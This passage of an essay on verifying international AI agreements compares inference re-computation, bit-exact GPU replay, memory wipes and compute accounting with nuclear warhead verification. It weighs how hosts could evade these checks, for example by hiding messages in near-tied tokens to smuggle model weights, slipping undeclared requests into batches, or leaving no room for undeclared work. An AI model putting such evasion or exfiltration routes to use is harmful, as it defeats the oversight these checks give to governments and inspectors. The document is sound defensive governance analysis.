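But a language model writes one token at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny shift can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the token with the highest score.

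### Setting a tolerance

Karvonen's group avoids the problem of diverging answers by giving the inspector's copy of the model the host's complete answer. At each position, the copy computes which token it would have generated next. A mismatch at one position then doesn't affect later ones, and the copy can process all positions at once.

Chatbots usually add random noise to the scores so that their answers vary. The host and the inspector use the same random seed, which gives them the same noise. Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the model's score for token *i*, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> the noise for that token, and *T* the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strong the noise is. The model picks the token with the highest total

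*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*<sub>*i*</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

If the host recorded token *h* and the inspector's copy prefers token *v*, the gap between them is

*d* = *z*<sub>*v*</sub> − *z*<sub>*h*</sub>

The gap is zero when the copy and the host choose the same token. If the copy gives "river" a total of 7.31 and "stream" 7.30, and the host's answer says "stream", the gap is 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. If the copy had given "stream" only 4.10, the gap would be 3.21, which would suggest that the host used a different model or different settings.

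A single token is rarely enough to tell whether someone cheated, so the method caps extreme gaps and averages over many tokens. The group measured how large this average can get without cheating by running the correct model on two types of GPU and splitting it across the chips in different ways. The inspector then sets her limit just above that range. The group judged its results at a limit that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest batches of tokens.

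The tests used three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and about a million tokens per set-up. When the set-up was correct, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. The tests also covered changes that a host might make to save money or hide something. Storing the weights with 4 bits each instead of 16 was almost always detectable within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing some of the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect on the two smaller models.

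Detection is much faster if the host also records a *fingerprint*, a compressed sample of the values inside the model. With fingerprints, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights. But a correct fingerprint does not show that the host chose its tokens properly, because the host could write any text and then calculate the fingerprint for it.

Mixed hardware weakened the test for the largest model. When the honest range covered several types of set-up, the inspector could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When she used the same GPUs and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were again enough to detect the change. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded one correct implementation from the honest range for this model, because its deviations were about as large as those from the 8-bit change. The parties still have to decide how much difference to accept,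 even after measuring how much honest machines differ.

These results complicate the sampling arithmetic. Cankaya cites an average answer length of 600 tokens, which is enough to expose 4-bit weights but not the 8-bit change. If the host always used a subtle change, the inspector could detect it by pooling several answers, but might miss it in a single false record. False alarms are also a problem. If the inspector judged each record separately and 1 percent of honest ones failed, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 30 false alarms.

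The tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. When two tokens are nearly tied, the host can choose between them without exceeding the limit. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the whole fleet runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer. Even so, this leak is far larger than the others they consider. Faking hardware failures, for example, would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

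### Repeating a calculation to the last bit

The surest way to close this gap is to do without a tolerance. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification*, Cankaya shows that most of the differences are not random at all. A second computer can reproduce them if the host records five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the host divided the model among its chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

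Of these five, only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number. When all five were fixed, ordinary software on Nvidia GPUs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they became available.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so in principle a facility could check work from Nvidia chips without trusting any Nvidia chip. In a test on a model with 4 billion weights, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values from one of the model's attention blocks. It also reproduced complete runs of the model on short texts on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The one remaining failure was on the newer H100 with a text of 100 tokens. Nvidia's library used a routine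 that Cankaya had not decoded, and 38 percent of the values in one step came out differently.

Exact repetition can also reveal undeclared work. Suppose a host declares a batch of 16 requests but secretly adds a seventeenth. The extra request can change how the GPU splits its sums, and so alter the last digits of the other 16 answers. An inspector who repeats the work on a different type of GPU cannot detect this change, because it is no larger than the normal difference between the two types.

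The signal is sometimes missing. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results, and batch size had no effect on the results when the model read texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes results independent of batch size, which makes re-computation easier but removes the trace of an extra request. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the inspector wants to check.

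The method does not yet cover training, which often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The program has also not imitated chips from other makers. Nor has it imitated mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token and include most leading models. However, when Cankaya ran such models repeatedly on the same GPUs, they gave identical results, with one exception.

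### Looking for undeclared work

Taps at the edge of a data centre show what goes in and out. A host could still do forbidden work inside and send out only a short result, so the inspector also needs evidence of what the machines compute.

A large model takes up a lot of memory, so an inspector can leave no room for one by making the host fill its memory with numbers she can check. The engineering firm Amodo Design has tried this, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The inspector sends a random starting value, and the host's machine uses it to calculate a long series of numbers, each depending on earlier ones. She then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each answer.

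The time limit stops the host from keeping its own data in memory and calculating the missing numbers on demand. The firm assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which its processor could calculate 40,900 hashes. The series must therefore be built so that replacing any missing number takes more hashes than that, and the firm chose a minimum of 65,536.

The method filled more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, plus an attached disk. The firm estimates from tests on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs that the method would take 43 minutes on one unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Including the unit's disks, it could take more than 24 hours. Disks slow down sharply during long writes, and the test disk averaged only about 160 megabytes a second, against an advertised 4,000.

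Some memory has to stay free for the operating system and drivers. The firm hopes to keep this below one gigabyte, which could still hold a model with about two billion weights at 4 bits each. The host also has to fill all connected machines at the same time, or it could move its data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and the firm has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

A wipe shows only that the memory was clear at that moment. Anything the host loads afterwards has to come through the taps, so the two checks depend on each other. The inspector could also test memory during normal work by asking for a piece of data that the host says is in a certain server. According to the draft, reading it there takes up to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no one who has shown that a probe on the network can detect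 this difference.

The inspector can compare the declared work with what the machines could have done. A site with 1,000 GPUs has 24,000 GPU-hours a day. If re-computation shows that the declared work needs only 21,000, she can ask about the other 3,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI report, describes this kind of accounting, which Cankaya's draft only sketches.

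*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring spare capacity directly by giving a GPU timed puzzles. The GPU has to multiply two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and a GPU that is busy with other work should take longer. To check the result *C*, the inspector picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

For tables with 8,192 rows and columns, this test takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than the puzzle itself. Rounding is a problem here too, because it can make a correct result fail the test by a tiny amount. Whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit would avoid this.

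*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes moving the check closer to the chip. A second processor would keep a log of the chip's operations, read parts of its memory and re-compute a random sample of the values there. The paper estimates that writing the software to translate ordinary programs into such logs would take about four person-years.

The 2024 report favours limiting the connections between chips over using power readings to recognise forbidden work. A group of 128 chips could have fast links among themselves but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text but too slow for the constant exchange of data in a large training run. Training and answering questions load the chips differently, but according to the report, power readings would probably not work against a state that tries to disguise one as the other.

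**Isolating the machines.** A host that controls the building could also send signals by radio, by sound or through the power lines. The draft proposes filters, shielding and deliberate noise to limit these channels to less than about a thousand bits a second, rather than block them completely. At that speed, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a password would take less than a second.

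### What exists so far

Few of these parts have gone beyond a laboratory, and nobody has put them together.

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network taps | on sale; the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to monitor its network |
| Gateway that both sides can check | simulated in software at 39 million bits a second |
| Comparing answers within a tolerance | tested on models with up to 30 billion weights |
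| Exact imitation of GPU rounding | tested on a model with 4 billion weights |
| Filling the memory | run on a Raspberry Pi; timed on an H200 server |
| Telling servers apart by response time | proposed |
| Isolated facility with three clusters | designed |
| Accounting for all capacity | sketched |

A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion bits a second, about 2,500 times the speed of the simulated gateway. Cankaya and colleagues note that other groups have built devices that clean up packet headers at full speed, though only for one trusted owner. They expect a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

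### Objections and replies

One reader of the draft objected that the system cannot work without a reliable way to track chips, because a government and its companies could build data centres that the inspector does not know about. Cankaya agreed but treats this as a separate problem whose solutions are more political than technical. Proofs of training would also miss work done in such data centres.

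The 2024 report from Cankaya's institute called a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". Under the draft's proposal, each side has to trust only one of the facility's clusters and the glass between the clusters. This removes the need for a jointly trusted chip but creates practical problems that the draft doesn't solve. Someone has to install each side's machines, supply them with power and feed in the data without creating a new way for information to leak out. The clusters also must not share a flaw, which is hard to guarantee when only a few companies make advanced chips.

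An attacker could also build a copy of the system and practise on it in secret. Cankaya replies that a state that wants to stay in the agreement must never get caught, while its attack has to get past every layer of defence each time. This argument is persuasive for cheating that has to continue for months, but weaker for an inspector stealing the host's weights, because the theft would need to succeed only once.

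The hardest objection, which Cankaya raises in the draft, is that a mismatch could come from a software error or a stray cosmic ray as well as from cheating. If one honest record in 100,000 failed this way, 3,000 checks a day would produce roughly one false alarm a month. An inspector who treated every false alarm as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes extensive tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and then an agreed series of steps after a mismatch in which the host discloses more and more until the cause is clear. The draft does not specify these steps, and each one would require the host to reveal more of what the system is supposed to protect.

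## What carries over from warheads to AI

For an AI check, the two sides can at least agree beforehand on what the host will disclose if the check fails, and in which order. In most of the warhead methods, physics determines what a failed test reveals. The table lists this difference and several others.

| Method | What it compares | What is secret | Source of the reference | What the inspector sees | What a failed test costs the host | Status |
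|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton preloaded detectors | neutron shadows of two warheads | shape and materials | a deployed missile | the agreed total everywhere | part of the radiograph | tested on metal cubes |
| MIT foil | X-ray lines of two warheads | amount of each isotope | a trusted warhead | lines weakened by a secret foil | the difference in thickness | tested on metal plates |
| MIT reciprocal mask | neutron images of two pits | shape and isotopes | a trusted warhead's pit | a flat image, a blended spectrum | how the pits differ | simulated |
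| MIT single-pixel filter | neutron spectra of two pits | mass and isotopes | a trusted warhead's pit | the spectrum of pit and filter together | how the pits differ | tested on substitute metals |
| Sandia rotating mask | radiation from two items | internal layout | a warhead trusted now or later | a steady count, or two alarms | an image of the difference, unless alarms hide it | tested on warhead-like assemblies |
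| Warhead passports | records with treaty rules | place and history of each warhead | none | hashes, proofs, a few opened fields | an explanation of the exception | prototype with invented records |
| Proof of training | a training run with a committed description | weights, data, model design | none | hashes and short proofs | a dispute over faults and cheating | proposed; small parts measured |
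| Chip sampling | a chip with its design or a bought chip | the design, if the chip is not on sale | a shop or a design file | the chip's layout | an investigation; the chip is lost anyway | tested on four small chips |
| Re-computation | a recorded answer with a repeated one | weights and customers' data | the repeated run | hashes and a verdict | disclosure until the cause is clear | parts tested, whole only designed |

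Every warhead measurement needs a genuine weapon as its reference, which is the hardest item in the table to obtain. Warhead verification is ahead of AI verification in testing, though Philippe and colleagues used stand-ins for warheads, as did Engel and Danagoulian, and Hecla and Danagoulian used only simulations. Sandia has come closest to testing with a real warhead.

### Five premises

The argument for borrowing from warhead inspections has five premises:

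1. There is something genuine to compare with.
2. A forbidden item differs measurably from a permitted one.
3. The test can cancel the host's secrets or keep them inside.
4. The host has to commit before the inspector chooses.
5. The items that the host declares are the ones that matter.

If all five hold, a modest number of random checks can expose cheating and reveal little else.

The premise that the inspector has a genuine item for comparison holds for chips on sale, since an inspector can buy one. It is doubtful for a chip that a state builds only for itself, where the inspector is no better off than with a warhead. The premise means something different for workloads. A treaty can require ten warheads to be identical, but nobody wants to train the same model ten times, so there is no reference run that all the others should match. Re-computation instead repeats the recorded work and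 compares the result with the record, which shows whether the host recorded the work truthfully. To decide whether the work was allowed, the inspector also needs a list of approved models or a rule such as a limit on computing.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount this in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Their point is fair for a model's future behavior, but some rules concern things that leave traces. A timing test can reveal a chip with twice the declared speed, and an unapproved model gives different answers from the approved one. *Verifiable constraints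 on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inspectors can even distinguish answering questions from training a frontier model, because only question answering splits naturally into separate compartments. But a small hidden circuit in a chip may leave no trace that an inspector can practically look for.

**Protected secrets.** A preload cancels a warhead's secret design out of the measurement. The method doesn't suit chips because they vary too much, but a chip already on sale has little design left to hide. AI workloads have no similar cancellation, so the model weights must either stay inside a facility, behind walls and one-way links, or be hidden by a zero-knowledge proof, which requires extra computation and has not yet been done at full scale.

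Neither solution addresses what an inspector can infer from a long series of honest results. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that such a series could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially when combined with satellite images and information on power use and hiring. Small dose errors add up similarly over many warhead inspections, and re-computation would involve far more checks. Daley wants systems that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the host confirm this separation, but says it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

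**Commitment before choice** is the premise that transfers best. An inspector can pick chips after the host has installed them, and records after the host has hashed them. Commitments also take far fewer resources than with warheads, because a network tap can hash traffic all day, while every round of the Princeton protocol needs fresh detectors. But the inspector still has to use her right to choose. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspect site, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no member has ever done so.

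The premise that inspectors are checking the right items is equally weak for warheads, chips and workloads, because a host can hide any of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) built its original system around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections.

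AI poses a difficulty that warheads do not, because better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same amount of computing. A training run below an agreed limit may one day produce the kind of model that the limit was supposed to prevent. Daley adds that a finished model can gain abilities without further training if it uses more computing on each answer. An inspector could then verify every declared run correctly even though the agreement no longer served its purpose.

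### Two training runs that differ only in purpose

Suppose a state trains a model to find flaws in hospital software. An agreement permits the training run if the state will give the model to engineers who repair the flaws, but forbids it if the model will go to a unit that attacks foreign hospitals. Both runs use the same chips, power, code and data, and they produce identical weights if the host fixes the order of the floating-point additions.

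Let *Y* stand for everything the inspector observes during training. *Y* has the same probability distribution in both cases, so for any test she applies to it,

P(pass | forbidden run) = P(pass | permitted run)

Zero knowledge requires *Y* to look the same for every permitted item, but in this case it also looks the same for a forbidden one. So if honest hosts pass 99 percent of the time, cheating hosts do too. The test has completeness but no useful soundness, and more samples or better sensors can't change that.

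Only the second premise has failed. The inspector may have an approved run as a reference, but the forbidden run matches it perfectly. The other premises hold, because the host's secrets are safe, and the host committed to everything in time and declared the run in question.

Real cases will usually be less extreme. An attacker might train on different data, for example. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the origin of training data among the things inspectors could check now or soon, along with the amount, use and location of computing, but it does not list purpose. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and acknowledges that a workload's purpose is hard to define in a program.

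One response is to wait and judge a model's purpose when it is in use, because attacking a hospital involves different questions and answers from repairing its software. This works as long as the model stays on monitored machines. Nuclear safeguards handle purpose in a similar way. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that the IAEA checks that a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian by looking for diverted nuclear material. But diverted uranium is missing from the plant, so the same kind of check would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, which leaves the originals in place.

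A reviewer could also judge the purpose and vouch for it. In cryptography, an *oracle* is an outside source that a computation consults, such as a person's judgement or a physical experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove in a standard idealised model that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that consults an oracle. Such a method does exist if the oracle signs each answer. A reviewer who had seen the host's plans could therefore sign a finding that the purpose was permitted, and the host could prove that the finding existed without showing the plans. The inspector would still have to trust the reviewer.

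Negotiators can avoid the problem by leaving purpose out of the rule. In Daley's example, the United States and China have to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it, whatever the model is for. The hospital attacker would then comply by declaring the run. Its rival would know that a large model was coming, but not what the attacker would do with it.

### How much doubt to accept

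Even where all five premises hold, some doubt remains, and someone has to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and according to Daley neither came from a seismologist. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

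A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the test would leave. This real technical doubt was useful to opponents of a test ban, who assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheat and called the ban unverifiable. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be. Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training, where some objections will expose real defects and others will serve to block an agreement.

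A simple rule from cryptography, which *A system overview* applies to AI, shows how politics enters the arithmetic. Let *G* be what a host gains by cheating, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *L* > *G*

A detection chance just above 10 percent deters a host that would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if caught. If 1 percent of its records are false and every check of a false record exposes it, 11 random checks are enough. If the loss is only 12, the chance has to exceed 83 percent, which takes 179 checks. If the loss is below 10, no number of checks will deter the host. The size of *L* depends on how other governments respond, so a weak response can cancel the effect of a good detector. The rule also assumes that a host weighs gains and losses this way. A government that expects a permanent lead from one forbidden model may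 put *G* higher than any penalty.

A verification system gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after the host has trained and copied the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training and consequences that the parties have agreed on in advance.

### What specialists take from the nuclear record

Baker's 2023 study, an early and fairly optimistic one, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans. These systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them, though there may have been violations that nobody has discovered. Baker concludes that, with preparation, the main obstacles to verifying AI training through on-chip mechanisms would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. The preparation includes methods that protect secrets and an incomplete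 first system that governments can strengthen later. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, inspectors could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative technology, and some of them with existing hardware.

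Daley doubts that better tools necessarily bring agreement closer. A host that fears spying limits access, which leaves doubt. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the host's fear of spying. AI that analyses inspection data makes both detection and spying easier. Sandia's move from open data to two alarms offers some support for this account. Zero-knowledge methods are meant to break this cycle by giving the host less to fear. Daley accepts that such a protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but notes that it does not determine how much risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

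Panda and McKeon also see domestic and international politics as the main obstacle to robust nuclear verification, and expect the same for AI. They advise against planning around the worst case, whereas designers of AI verification systems often start by assuming a hostile state with every resource. That assumption is sensible when engineers are looking for weaknesses, but a negotiator who insists on it can always find a reason to refuse an agreement.

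In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University tried to measure the influence of politics on verification. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensively they check compliance, based on features such as depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scored 19. The study counts the Open Skies Treaty, which scored 36, as an exception in the other direction. Wan and colleagues find that political conditions during the negotiations explain these outliers better than the danger of the weapons does.

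The scores come from a two-day workshop and depend on weights that the team chose, so small differences mean little. Still, New START scored 57, second only to its predecessor START I, although its inspectors never authenticated a warhead. Governments evidently considered extensive verification worthwhile even without the methods physicists were developing for warheads.

Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and event-triggered checks to be more feasible for AI than deep access to systems and training data. These measures fall far short of the record of every workload that *A system overview* calls for. The disagreement is partly about what an agreement should achieve. Reports may be enough to warn rivals of large projects, but they cannot enforce a ban on particular uses.

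Others reject the comparison itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, factories and talent. This objection is strong against a cap on AI as a whole but weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips that an inspector can count. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, object to the order of work, because they consider governing AI at home harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

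### Working with a rival before there is a treaty

Nuclear rivals have often tested methods together long before reaching an agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, yet Baker found no known major failure in its network of about 300 sensor stations.

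Some of the cooperation took place at secret sites. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), a firsthand account by three physicists in Physics Today, includes a photograph of the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov with the American Thomas Cochran in Kazakhstan in 1986. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiments, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Black Sea measurements of a Soviet warhead followed in 1989, and later simulations drew on them.

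More recent exercises have involved friendlier partners. On 8 March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) rehearsed an inspection at a former Swiss air-defence site with the Swiss Armed Forces, Princeton and others. The task, described in UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), was to confirm that a storage site held no nuclear weapons. Such a check avoids the hardest part of authentication because there is no warhead design to protect. The main experiments with preloads, foils and rotating masks took place in American laboratories, so a Russian or Chinese delegation would probably want to repeat them before relying on the results.

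An AI programme could not take two decades. Daley proposes short cycles of testing in which agencies, AI companies and chip makers find out what a system detects, what it leaks and how fast it gives warning. The first cycles would be parallel national or unofficial exercises. Panda and McKeon recommend starting the technical work even while a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. A first joint trial of re-computation could use a model whose weights are already public. Both sides could then examine every mismatch in full without risking secrets, and learn how often results differ when neither side cheats.

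### Warhead tools without a treaty

Treaty inspectors have used radiation measurements, but to answer simpler questions than whether a warhead is genuine. Besides the neutron detector that distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25, American inspectors had an industrial X-ray machine at the gates of the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. According to Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, they used it to confirm that the plant was producing only permitted missiles with a single warhead. Glaser counts about 850 on-site inspections under the INF Treaty. Inspectors used both the neutron detector and the X-ray machine to settle questions that arose from the rules of an existing treaty.

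Warhead authentication has developed without a treaty that required it. The Trilateral Initiative worked on it from 1996, Britain and Norway from 2007, and the Princeton group from 2012. As of December 2026, no arms control treaty has adopted any of their methods. In 2023, Turturica and Iancu judged that decades of research had still not produced a fully worked-out protocol that both authenticates warheads and protects their secrets. Work continues in the form of expert advice. UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) announces that a panel on disarmament verification will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December.

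Demand for verification has meanwhile weakened. The 2026 review conference of the NPT ended without an agreed document, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers it unlikely that governments can rebuild the old treaty-based approach among three major nuclear powers. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which runs the database behind the Uppsala scores, found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice.

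Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a tool for checking AI training has to exist before negotiations begin, because states will not sign what they cannot verify. The warhead record suggests that having a tool is not enough. When negotiators had no such tool, they limited missiles and bombers, which were easier to count than warheads. An AI agreement could similarly begin with data centres and chips, leaving proofs of training and re-computation for later. Baker's history suggests that such a start can lead to something stronger, though governments made the greatest improvements to nuclear safeguards only after inspectors had missed Iraq's weapons programme.
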